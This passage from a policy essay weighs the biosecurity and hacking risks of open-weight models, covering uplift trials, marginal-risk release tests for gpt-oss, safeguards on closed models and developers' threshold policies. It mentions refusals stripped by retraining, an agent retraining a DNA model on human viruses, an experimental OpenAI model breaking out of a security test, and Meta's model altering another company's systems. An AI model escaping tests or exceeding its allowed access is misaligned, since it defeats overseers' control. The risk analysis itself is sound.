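All these results could understate the present danger, first because they come from older models. The laboratory participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and by mid-2026 open-weight models had surpassed most of the models they used. In CAISI's general tests, GLM-5.2 most closely matched GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the laboratory trial ended. The best model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 49% on routine laboratory methods, and Kimi K3 later scored 59%. On dangerous pathogens, the models in the study averaged 41% and Kimi K3 scored 60%, though on a newer version of the test.

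There is little direct evidence on how much open-weight models help with laboratory work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) compares models' reports on a harmless laboratory technique, as graded by a molecular biologist. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest effort setting, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Kimi K3 also scored 75% at the effort setting used for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 refused to answer. The comparison used one question and one grader, so it shows only that the open models are competitive on this kind of task.

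The laboratory trial was also too small for the actual success rates. Its organisers had planned for about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would matter a great deal for public safety, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Experts may gain more than novices. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained biologist can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, which their participants found hardest. Experts also start closer to success. If a model doubled everyone's chances, a novice might go from 1% to 2% while a trained biologist went from 20% to 40%. Gupta and colleagues exclude skilled people from their framework because they are already capable, which leaves open how much more capable a model would make them. The best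 evidence in their survey is old. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students on written tasks and found at most mild uplift. METR has called for work on expert trials to begin now, but warns that they will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

The trials also treated AI as an adviser that answers questions, whereas agents can now do some of the work. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes agents that can run specialised biological design tools, which people previously needed training to use. This could give novices access to the tools and let experts test many more designs. In the team's experiment, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to retrain Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers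 had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The retrained model was better at predicting the viruses in its new training data, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. The three researchers think the danger from this model is low because better ones are already public.

The design tools are less reliable than some headlines suggest. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents can use protein design tools effectively but do so inconsistently. The originality of the results is also disputed. In 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers used a DNA model to generate working viruses that infect bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with some academic background in such viruses, compares this to training a language model on many copies of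 a famous poem and then asking it for a poem with the same story and opening line. On this view, the model mostly produced variations on its training data.

The strongest of these objections are the age of the models and the small sample, because both come from the trial's own data and the later reanalysis. The argument about experts is plausible but has hardly been tested. The argument about agents concerns a new route to harm, but the demonstrations so far cover only steps done on a computer, and someone would still have to make the design in a laboratory.

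### When belief matters more than help

A model could also raise the danger without helping anyone, if people attempt attacks because they think it will help. If confidence in AI doubled the number of attempts and the chance of success stayed the same, the expected number of successful attacks would double too. An uplift trial can't detect an increase in attempts, because it assigns tasks to people who have already agreed to try.

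The trials suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Over the eight-week laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. In the computer trial, people using models were more confident than the others, but even when they said they were completely certain, they averaged only about 45%. An attacker with false confidence might also choose biology over a simpler weapon and fail, so total harm could rise or fall.

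*Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), starts from the idea that national leaders act more on their reading of a rival's intentions than on the facts. If American politicians and companies describe AI as a possibly world-ending technology that China must not have, Chinese leaders may suspect that the United States wants biological weapons too, and respond. The actual ability of any model, open or closed, would matter little to that decision.

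People have at least begun trying to use AI to develop bioweapons. NTI notes that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report was its first to document misuse that could support bioweapons development, and that Google reported one user who tried to create a development guide. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude supplied information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen. These cases are evidence of interest, but NTI stresses that intent is hard to infer when the same tools are used in ordinary medicine.

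### Results that would show a real change in risk

The most useful result would come from a laboratory trial that compared models on either side of a flagged level. Comparing a flagged model with the internet shows whether AI helps, but an older, unflagged model might have helped just as much. Anthropic's planning trial included an unflagged model, but the trial was small and involved no laboratory work. A stronger trial would have four groups, each using a different resource: the internet alone, an unflagged model, a flagged model, and a leading open-weight model with its refusals removed. If the last two groups did similarly well and clearly beat the first two, the flagged level would mark a real change and the open-weight model would have reached it. If all three AI groups did about equally well, the level would have little meaning.

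METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points in success as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If the baseline is the internet-only group's 6.6%, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. The 2025 trial was close to that size. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would need about 320 per group. If a trial of that larger size used 2026 models and people trained to use them well, and still found almost no difference, it would be good evidence that high test scores had overstated the danger from novices, though it would not settle the question for experts.

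In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents judged that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They expected risk to rise much less than skill, which suggests they saw laboratory skill as only one of several barriers. Their estimate is a judgement, and the study's forecasters had greatly overestimated how many of the AI group would complete the core tasks, predicting 27% when the actual figure was 5%.

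Time is a bigger obstacle to running such trials than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for developing LAB-Bench, but four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a later trial finds a problem, the developer can then tighten the model's safeguards. METR adds that this works only for releases a developer can reverse. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to finish before the weights came out.

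## Should a release be judged by what it adds to models already public?

Laboratory trials take months, so developers have mostly relied on written tests to decide whether to publish weights. They can use the scores in two ways. An absolute threshold, such as OpenAI's High level, requires stronger safeguards for any model above it, regardless of what else people can download. A marginal-risk test counts only the risk a model adds to a baseline, which is often the models and tools already available.

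A model can pass a test based on a fixed danger threshold and fail one based on what it adds to public models, or the reverse. Suppose testers score dangerous ability on a scale where the threshold is 120. If the best public model scores 125, a new one at 126 is over the threshold but adds almost nothing. If the best public model scores 60, a new one at 90 is well under the threshold but raises the best public score by half.

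Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating the absolute chance that a model will cause one. Giving two models the same questions and comparing their answers is much simpler. European transport regulation also judges risk by comparison, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks most useful where a model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

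### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, which it kept closed and treated as High in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the downloaded weights, so refusal rates for the released version would have revealed little about the danger.

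Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead estimated how dangerous a hostile user could make the larger gpt-oss model. The OpenAI team assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking, and kept both private.

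To judge absolute risk, they compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It scored below the median expert's 42% at finding faults in published laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. In hacking, retrained gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

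OpenAI judged marginal risk by comparing the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss averaged about 3 to 5 points more than R1-0528. The other two models came out too late for those tests, so OpenAI ran them on its own. There, gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and within the margin of error of all three models on long questions about making biological threats. It scored clearly higher than them on a new set of questions about 52 unpublished protocols, but still below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%.

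OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not substantially advance it. It also concluded that the model stayed below OpenAI's High danger threshold even after adversarial fine-tuning.

The marginal finding is firmer than the absolute one. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. Retraining them too would probably have narrowed their gap with gpt-oss. But any ability the researchers failed to bring out in gpt-oss would move that model closer to High, which weakens the absolute finding. They used a fairly small set of training data and simple tools, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

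### How far below High was it?

Scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was safely below High. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement, described o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on published protocols, so METR thought the High decision might depend heavily on that test.

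METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions holistically. It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR considered its five other urgent recommendations implemented. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not accept at the time of the release that the tests ruled out High. He estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as meeting that level, and a 35% chance for o3. He agreed that gpt-oss was probably not much better than other open models at helping with biology, but he thought the total risk from models this capable was more relevant to avoiding a race to the bottom.

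Greenblatt also guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 extra deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. An expected toll is a probability multiplied by a number of deaths, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 20 million people would give the same figure. His estimate allowed for the other models people could use, and he wrote that it would have been higher if OpenAI had been the only developer. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected that, over the longer term, it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

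His figure of 2,000 deaths and OpenAI's description of the marginal risk as "small" could both be right. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. OpenAI reported differences in test scores but did not estimate how many deaths a difference of a few points might mean.

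### Five small steps

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the best public model scores 100, the danger line is at 120, and developers may release any model that adds no more than 5% to the best one already public. If five developers release models in turn, each adding exactly 5%, the fourth model scores about 122 and crosses the line, even though every release followed the rule.

| Release | Ability | Gain over the best public model | Gain since the start |
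|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 115.8 | 5% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 121.6 | 5% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 27.6% |

Each of the five releases improves on the one before by 5% and passes, but together they add about 28% (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). The fourth crosses the danger line, although its developer did only what the first three developers had done. Fifteen such releases would double the original ability.

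*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the whole field without anyone detecting it. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method. They wrote that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical without any obvious jump, so developers should also consider absolute risk.

The baseline changed even during OpenAI's study. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained model. Their release reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss was no less capable than before.

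Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this approach as "based on a moving target" and lacking external oversight. It notes that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. The complaint about oversight is partly fair. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 22 recommendations, but OpenAI chose which to follow, acting on 11, and made the release decision itself.

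The five-step example oversimplifies by equating ability with danger. A 28% rise in test scores might make no difference to a novice who can't keep cells alive, while a single 5% step might supply the last thing a more skilled person lacked. But the example does show that the gains accumulate because the baseline moves up with every release. If the developers had kept the original model as the baseline and allowed a total gain of 10%, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

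### Would withholding a model change anything?

Defenders of the marginal test reply that refusing a release achieves little while an equally capable model stays public. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, an attacker could have used Kimi K2 instead, and everyone else would have had one fewer useful model. I think this reply is mostly right for a single decision about a model that really is no better than its rivals.

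The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects this reasoning, arguing that a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. The analogy is imperfect because a second laboratory has its own accidents and raises the combined monthly risk to almost 2%, while a second open model of equal capability gives an attacker mostly the same help as the first and may add very little. The analogy fits better where harm grows with the number of users, as Williams and colleagues expect with bad medical advice.

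For deliberate misuse, they list conditions under which adding another risky model would leave the total risk unchanged. Attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They are writing about companies that weaken safeguards because a rival has done so, but the conditions apply equally to new open-weight models.

Gpt-oss may not have met all of them. A model from the maker of ChatGPT attracts attention that one from a lesser-known developer might not. Gpt-oss also runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so people who could not run a much larger model can use it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only test scores, not differences such as ease of use.

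The evidence on combining models is mixed. In SecureBio's refusal tests, adding other models to DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly raised the number of dangerous prompts answered. But those tests measure whether models answer, and models also differ in the knowledge they can provide. Among the open models of 2026, Kimi K3 did best on routine laboratory methods and Beam did best on dangerous pathogens, so someone might learn more from both than from either alone.

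The defenders' reply is weakest when every developer relies on it. Each can justify a release by pointing to the others' models, and together these releases make the best public models more capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse case, in which companies also count the models they expect their rivals to release. Each might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

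### Which baseline?

OpenAI's High level is defined by comparison with the tools available in 2021. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which baseline to use and whether it should move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers' policies do not consistently specify which baseline applies.

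Comparing a new model only with other open models suits a developer that wants to know what its own release would change. Neither the new model nor the existing ones can be withdrawn once released, and the developer can't enforce safeguards on any of them. But this baseline rises with every open release.

Including hosted models in the comparison makes almost any open release look harmless, because the closed frontier is usually ahead. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the hosted model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the attacker always gets past the safeguards and that OpenAI never bans the account.

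A fairer comparison would use hosted models with their safeguards on, but those safeguards vary too much to make a stable baseline. For example, after GPT-5.5's refusals dropped in mid-2026, the same open model would have added less risk than a few weeks earlier, only because OpenAI's safeguards had weakened.

A test that uses the internet alone as its baseline measures everything AI adds, including what earlier releases contributed. But once a public model has exceeded the danger threshold, every later model of similar ability will exceed it too, even if it adds nothing to what is already public. Developers can then no longer use the test to judge whether withholding a model would help.

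A fixed baseline is therefore better for judging how dangerous a model is, while a baseline of current open models is better for judging how much one release matters. The release most worth stopping is the first to cross the fixed threshold, even if it is only a small advance on existing open models. After that, withholding similar models achieves much less, and other defences, such as screening DNA orders, become more important. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

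### The same test in late 2026

OpenAI's two comparisons would give different results in biology for the open models of late 2026. Beam would easily pass a marginal test, since it led the other open models only on dangerous pathogens, by a fraction of a point. But its pathogen score was 27% higher than gpt-oss-120b's, almost the same rise as in the five-step example.

OpenAI's absolute argument for gpt-oss was that it was mostly behind o3, a model OpenAI had not flagged. That argument would not work for GLM-5.2, which did at least as well in virology as GPT-5, a model OpenAI had flagged. A developer as cautious as OpenAI would have to treat GLM-5.2 as High. A full repeat of the study would also include hostile retraining, which raised gpt-oss's biology scores and might do the same for newer models.

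If open models are the baseline, even a flagged model might now pass the marginal test. Across SecureBio's tests of routine methods, dangerous pathogens and rare knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores on average about 2 points higher than the best open model on each test. The retrained gpt-oss had beaten R1-0528 by more, 3 to 5 points. The scores come from different graders and editions of the tests, and retraining could widen GPT-5.5's lead. But if the scores are taken at face value, OpenAI could publish the weights of GPT-5.5, a High model, on the same marginal grounds that it used for gpt-oss.

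## Do closed developers' safeguards still matter when open models are months behind?

The argument that one more open release adds little risk also applies to closed models' safeguards. If anyone can download a model about as good as GPT-5, OpenAI's classifiers and account bans may only send attackers to that model instead. SecureBio drew this conclusion from its refusal tests, in which a few closed models had the strongest safeguards. It wrote that even these "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are free.

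This substitution argument holds only if the open model is good enough for what the attacker wants to do, and the attacker knows about it and can run or rent it.

How capable a model must be to help with an attack depends on the task. Kimi K3 scores within about five points of GPT-5.5 on the three written biology tests with results for both, but nobody has shown that either model can help a novice complete the laboratory work. If an attack requires an ability that only the newest closed models have, the safeguards on those models still hinder it.

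The largest open models are hard to run at home but easy and cheap to rent. Even at half a byte each, Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about 250 gigabytes, three times the memory of the single chip that runs gpt-oss-120b. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without using their developers' own services, and a full attack run with either costs less than $50 at advertised prices. But renting a model leaves a payment record, and the host could filter requests.

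Open models are also well known. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. He also describes a case in which defenders, rather than attackers, switched to an open model. An experimental OpenAI model had broken out of a security test and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

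Even if most attackers meet each condition for switching to an open model, far fewer may meet all three. Suppose that 80% of the people whom a closed model turns away know of an open one, 80% of those can run or rent it, and 80% of those find it good enough. Then 51% switch (0.8³), and the safeguards still stop about half. The people stopped will mostly be the less capable ones, but the closed developers wrote their thresholds with novices in mind. Some people will also try the closed model first, which gives its developer a chance to notice them.

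### The lag as time to prepare

AISI calls the same gap preparation time, because defenders can use the most capable closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits, came out in August. Those organisations had about four months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable tool. Security researchers quoted in WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also thought companies patching with closed models may still have an edge over attackers using open ones.

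Safeguards give defenders time to use a closed model's capabilities before attackers can get them from an open one. Without safeguards, an attacker could use the closed model from the day it went on sale, and the lag would protect nobody. Safeguards that also block defenders waste part of this time, as Hugging Face found. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student whom Hall interviewed, says some providers give special access to researchers working on defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

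AISI makes the argument only for hacking and warns against applying its results to other fields. The argument is harder to make for biology. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to every customer, although GLM-5.3 has since proved able to turn a published patch into an attack before users install it. People's susceptibility to a virus can't be patched this way, and vaccines and better ventilation take years to reach everyone.

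Screening of DNA orders could improve faster. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon after Claude Opus 4 launched, Greenblatt argued that better screening software and serious checks on customers could remove most of the risk from amateurs. He did not expect this to work once models can help with frontier weapons research.

### From a flag to a download

Anthropic first flagged a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The table shows when an equivalent open model would have appeared under three lags: roughly the range testers have found for general ability and hacking, plus a longer one.

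| Lag | Open equivalent of a model from May 2025 | Time available for download by December 2026 | Closed models still without an open equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | September 2025 | 15 months | Those released since August 2026 |
| 8 months | January 2026 | 11 months | Those released since April 2026 |
| 12 months | May 2026 | 7 months | Those released since December 2025 |

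Under all three lags, a model as capable as Opus 4 would have been available to download for at least seven months by December 2026. The dates are illustrative because Opus 4's biological ability is hard to determine. GPT-5's is easier to determine. OpenAI flagged GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched GPT-5's text-only virology score by April 2026, so the lag on that test was at most eight months.

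Safeguards on a closed model from 2025 therefore do little in late 2026 to stop an attacker who is willing to switch to an open one. Safeguards on the newest closed models still limit misuse of capabilities developed in the last four to twelve months, which open models don't yet have. That window moves forward as closed developers release more capable models.

Greenblatt guessed that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where only well-safeguarded closed models had that ability. At that rate, a four-month lag before open models catch up would prevent roughly 33,000 expected deaths, an eight-month lag 67,000, and a twelve-month lag 100,000. The lag would prevent these deaths even if nobody used the time to prepare, because attackers would have the ability for a shorter period.

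A delay also saves these lives only once. If nothing else changes during the lag, the full annual death toll begins when the open model arrives. If governments and DNA suppliers used the lag to halve the risk, they would prevent 50,000 expected deaths in every later year, which is more each year than the four-month delay saved in total. How people use the delay can therefore matter much more than a few months' difference in its length.

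The estimate of 100,000 deaths is very uncertain. Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, and assumed the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of something worse than COVID-19. He says the estimate depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent.

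How much closed developers' safeguards matter also depends on whether the newest abilities are more dangerous than those already public. If the main danger is a novice making a known pathogen, better safeguards on later closed models add little protection once an open model is capable enough to help. If danger keeps rising with ability, the latest few months of progress are the most important to guard. Greenblatt expects deaths to keep rising as models make amateurs more likely to succeed and then begin to help design new weapons. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons reflects the same concern.

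The case for guarding the newest abilities is stronger in hacking, because defenders can fix the security flaws that older models can find. Progress in hacking has also come in bursts. AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. Four months that include such a jump may help defenders more than a year of slow progress.

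### How the threshold policies treat rivals

In April 2025, before it had flagged any model for biology, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow for less careful competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

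An open-weight model with High ability would seem to fit the clause, since its developer cannot enforce classifiers or bans on downloaded copies. The requirement not to increase overall risk would be the hardest to meet, because OpenAI would need good evidence that nearly everyone its safeguards now stop could get the same help elsewhere. This is the strongest form of the substitution argument, and a high test score for GLM-5.2 would not be enough to establish it. OpenAI still classed GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, and in May it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

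Anthropic made a larger change in a policy rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will promote the industry-wide recommendations, but according to the July text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

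Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Unlike the substitution argument, which is about attackers switching models, this argument is about developers falling behind, and it would apply even if every rival kept its weights private.

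For known biological and chemical weapons, where open models have come closest, Anthropic still plans after the rewrite to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. Its own commitments differ more from its recommendations for the industry at higher levels. For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry have security able to resist well-resourced attackers, but commits itself to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

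An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations, mostly once models can automate AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their standard or delay until it can. Anthropic makes no such commitment for when a competitor has an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a situation open-weight releases could create. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

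The new policy also sets conditions for using a marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic judges the absolute risk from AI across the industry to be high, and goes ahead partly because its models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how much the comparison influenced the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. OpenAI's clause requires public acknowledgement but doesn't specify any extra approval.

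### The American review of frontier models

The US government's own review process appears to exclude open-weight models as of early December 2026. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed the major AI companies a framework for testing these models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says the government is asking developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber ability. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

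The White House has not published the framework, so these accounts depend on people who have seen it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unresolved. Xinhua also reported that open-weight models exempt at first might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. The government does not seem to consider ability in biology, the reason for the first flags, when deciding which models to ask for.

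The scheme is less voluntary for closed models than it sounds. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad release in July. An American company could therefore have to delay a closed model while a Chinese developer posts a similar one for download. Axios quoted the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it relies on companies choosing to cooperate.

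Defenders of the exemption say that a review before release suits closed models better than open ones. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that the two have different lifecycles and that treating them alike would create "paperwork without producing equal protection". But this difference also supports the opposite conclusion, because a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after launch, so a check beforehand matters most for open models, which nobody can recall.

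The exemption may not last. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Extend the thresholds, or give them up?

One response to the substitution argument is to apply the same limits to open releases as to closed ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that any reason for the government to supervise closed models also applies to open ones. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing version 1.2 less strictly because its weights would be open. He would make reviews mandatory and ban models that fail them.

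MacCarthy takes up the objection that users can strip the safeguards from an open model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, by fine-tuning the models or by training another model on their outputs. The comparison is weak, because a closed developer can watch for both and cut off the account. The comparison also matters less than he suggests, because a review could test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a ban would then depend on what the model can do.

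Enforcing the ban is harder. MacCarthy would put pressure on platforms such as Hugging Face and on the cloud companies that rent out computing power. He compares the ban to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals ignore them. People can substitute an open model for a closed one only if they can run or rent it. Pressure on platforms and cloud companies would make that harder, and it could work fairly well against novices who want a model as large as Beam. It would do less about small models, copies already downloaded, or hosts abroad. MacCarthy accepts that foreign jurisdictions are the real problem and proposes cooperation with China, using access to the American market as leverage. Transformer favours a less sweeping approach, in which evaluators would judge, for each level of ability, whether a model can be released safely under current conditions.

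Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American companies is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. He is probably right about determined and skilled attackers, at least for abilities that are already public. His argument is weaker for the months before an open equivalent exists.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first.

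That is fair for the higher thresholds but too strong for known biological weapons, where Anthropic still plans to maintain ASL-3 regardless of what others release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

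A threshold can influence other developers even if it no longer keeps an ability out of reach. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and says these became a basis for regulation, including in California. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, says one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. That aim did not require unbreakable commitments. But the influence has limits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries.

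Thresholds also lead developers to gather evidence that would otherwise be missing. Anthropic's planning trial with novices and OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss both tested a model against a threshold. Without such tests, nobody could tell which closed model an open model had caught up with in biology, or whether that closed model was worth worrying about.

Greenblatt would hold companies to their thresholds for a similar reason, but he would not campaign against open releases at this level of ability, because he thinks such releases reduce larger risks later. He would accept a company weakening its commitments on biological weapons if it made a clear public case that discussed the real downsides, though he thinks companies are unlikely to do so.

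## What did open-weight developers and the Chinese government do?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds bind only those two companies. Z.ai and Moonshot decide for themselves, within Chinese rules, what to do before they publish weights. In June and July 2026 both released strong models with few visible precautions. By the autumn they had become more careful. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese government proposed export controls on AI that would not restrict most open releases. Nearly all of these steps concern hacking, whereas the dangers that closed developers flagged in 2025 were mainly biological.

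### Z.ai

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without a safety framework, under an MIT licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the model. But when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai planned to use the time for testing and for strengthening its security controls, Axios reported, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

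The delay applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month among the ways to use the model at launch. Z.ai could still block a request or close an account on its own service.

Z.ai intended some of the hacking ability, since it had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. But in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 130 with a six-hour limit, and GLM-5.2 had solved 39.

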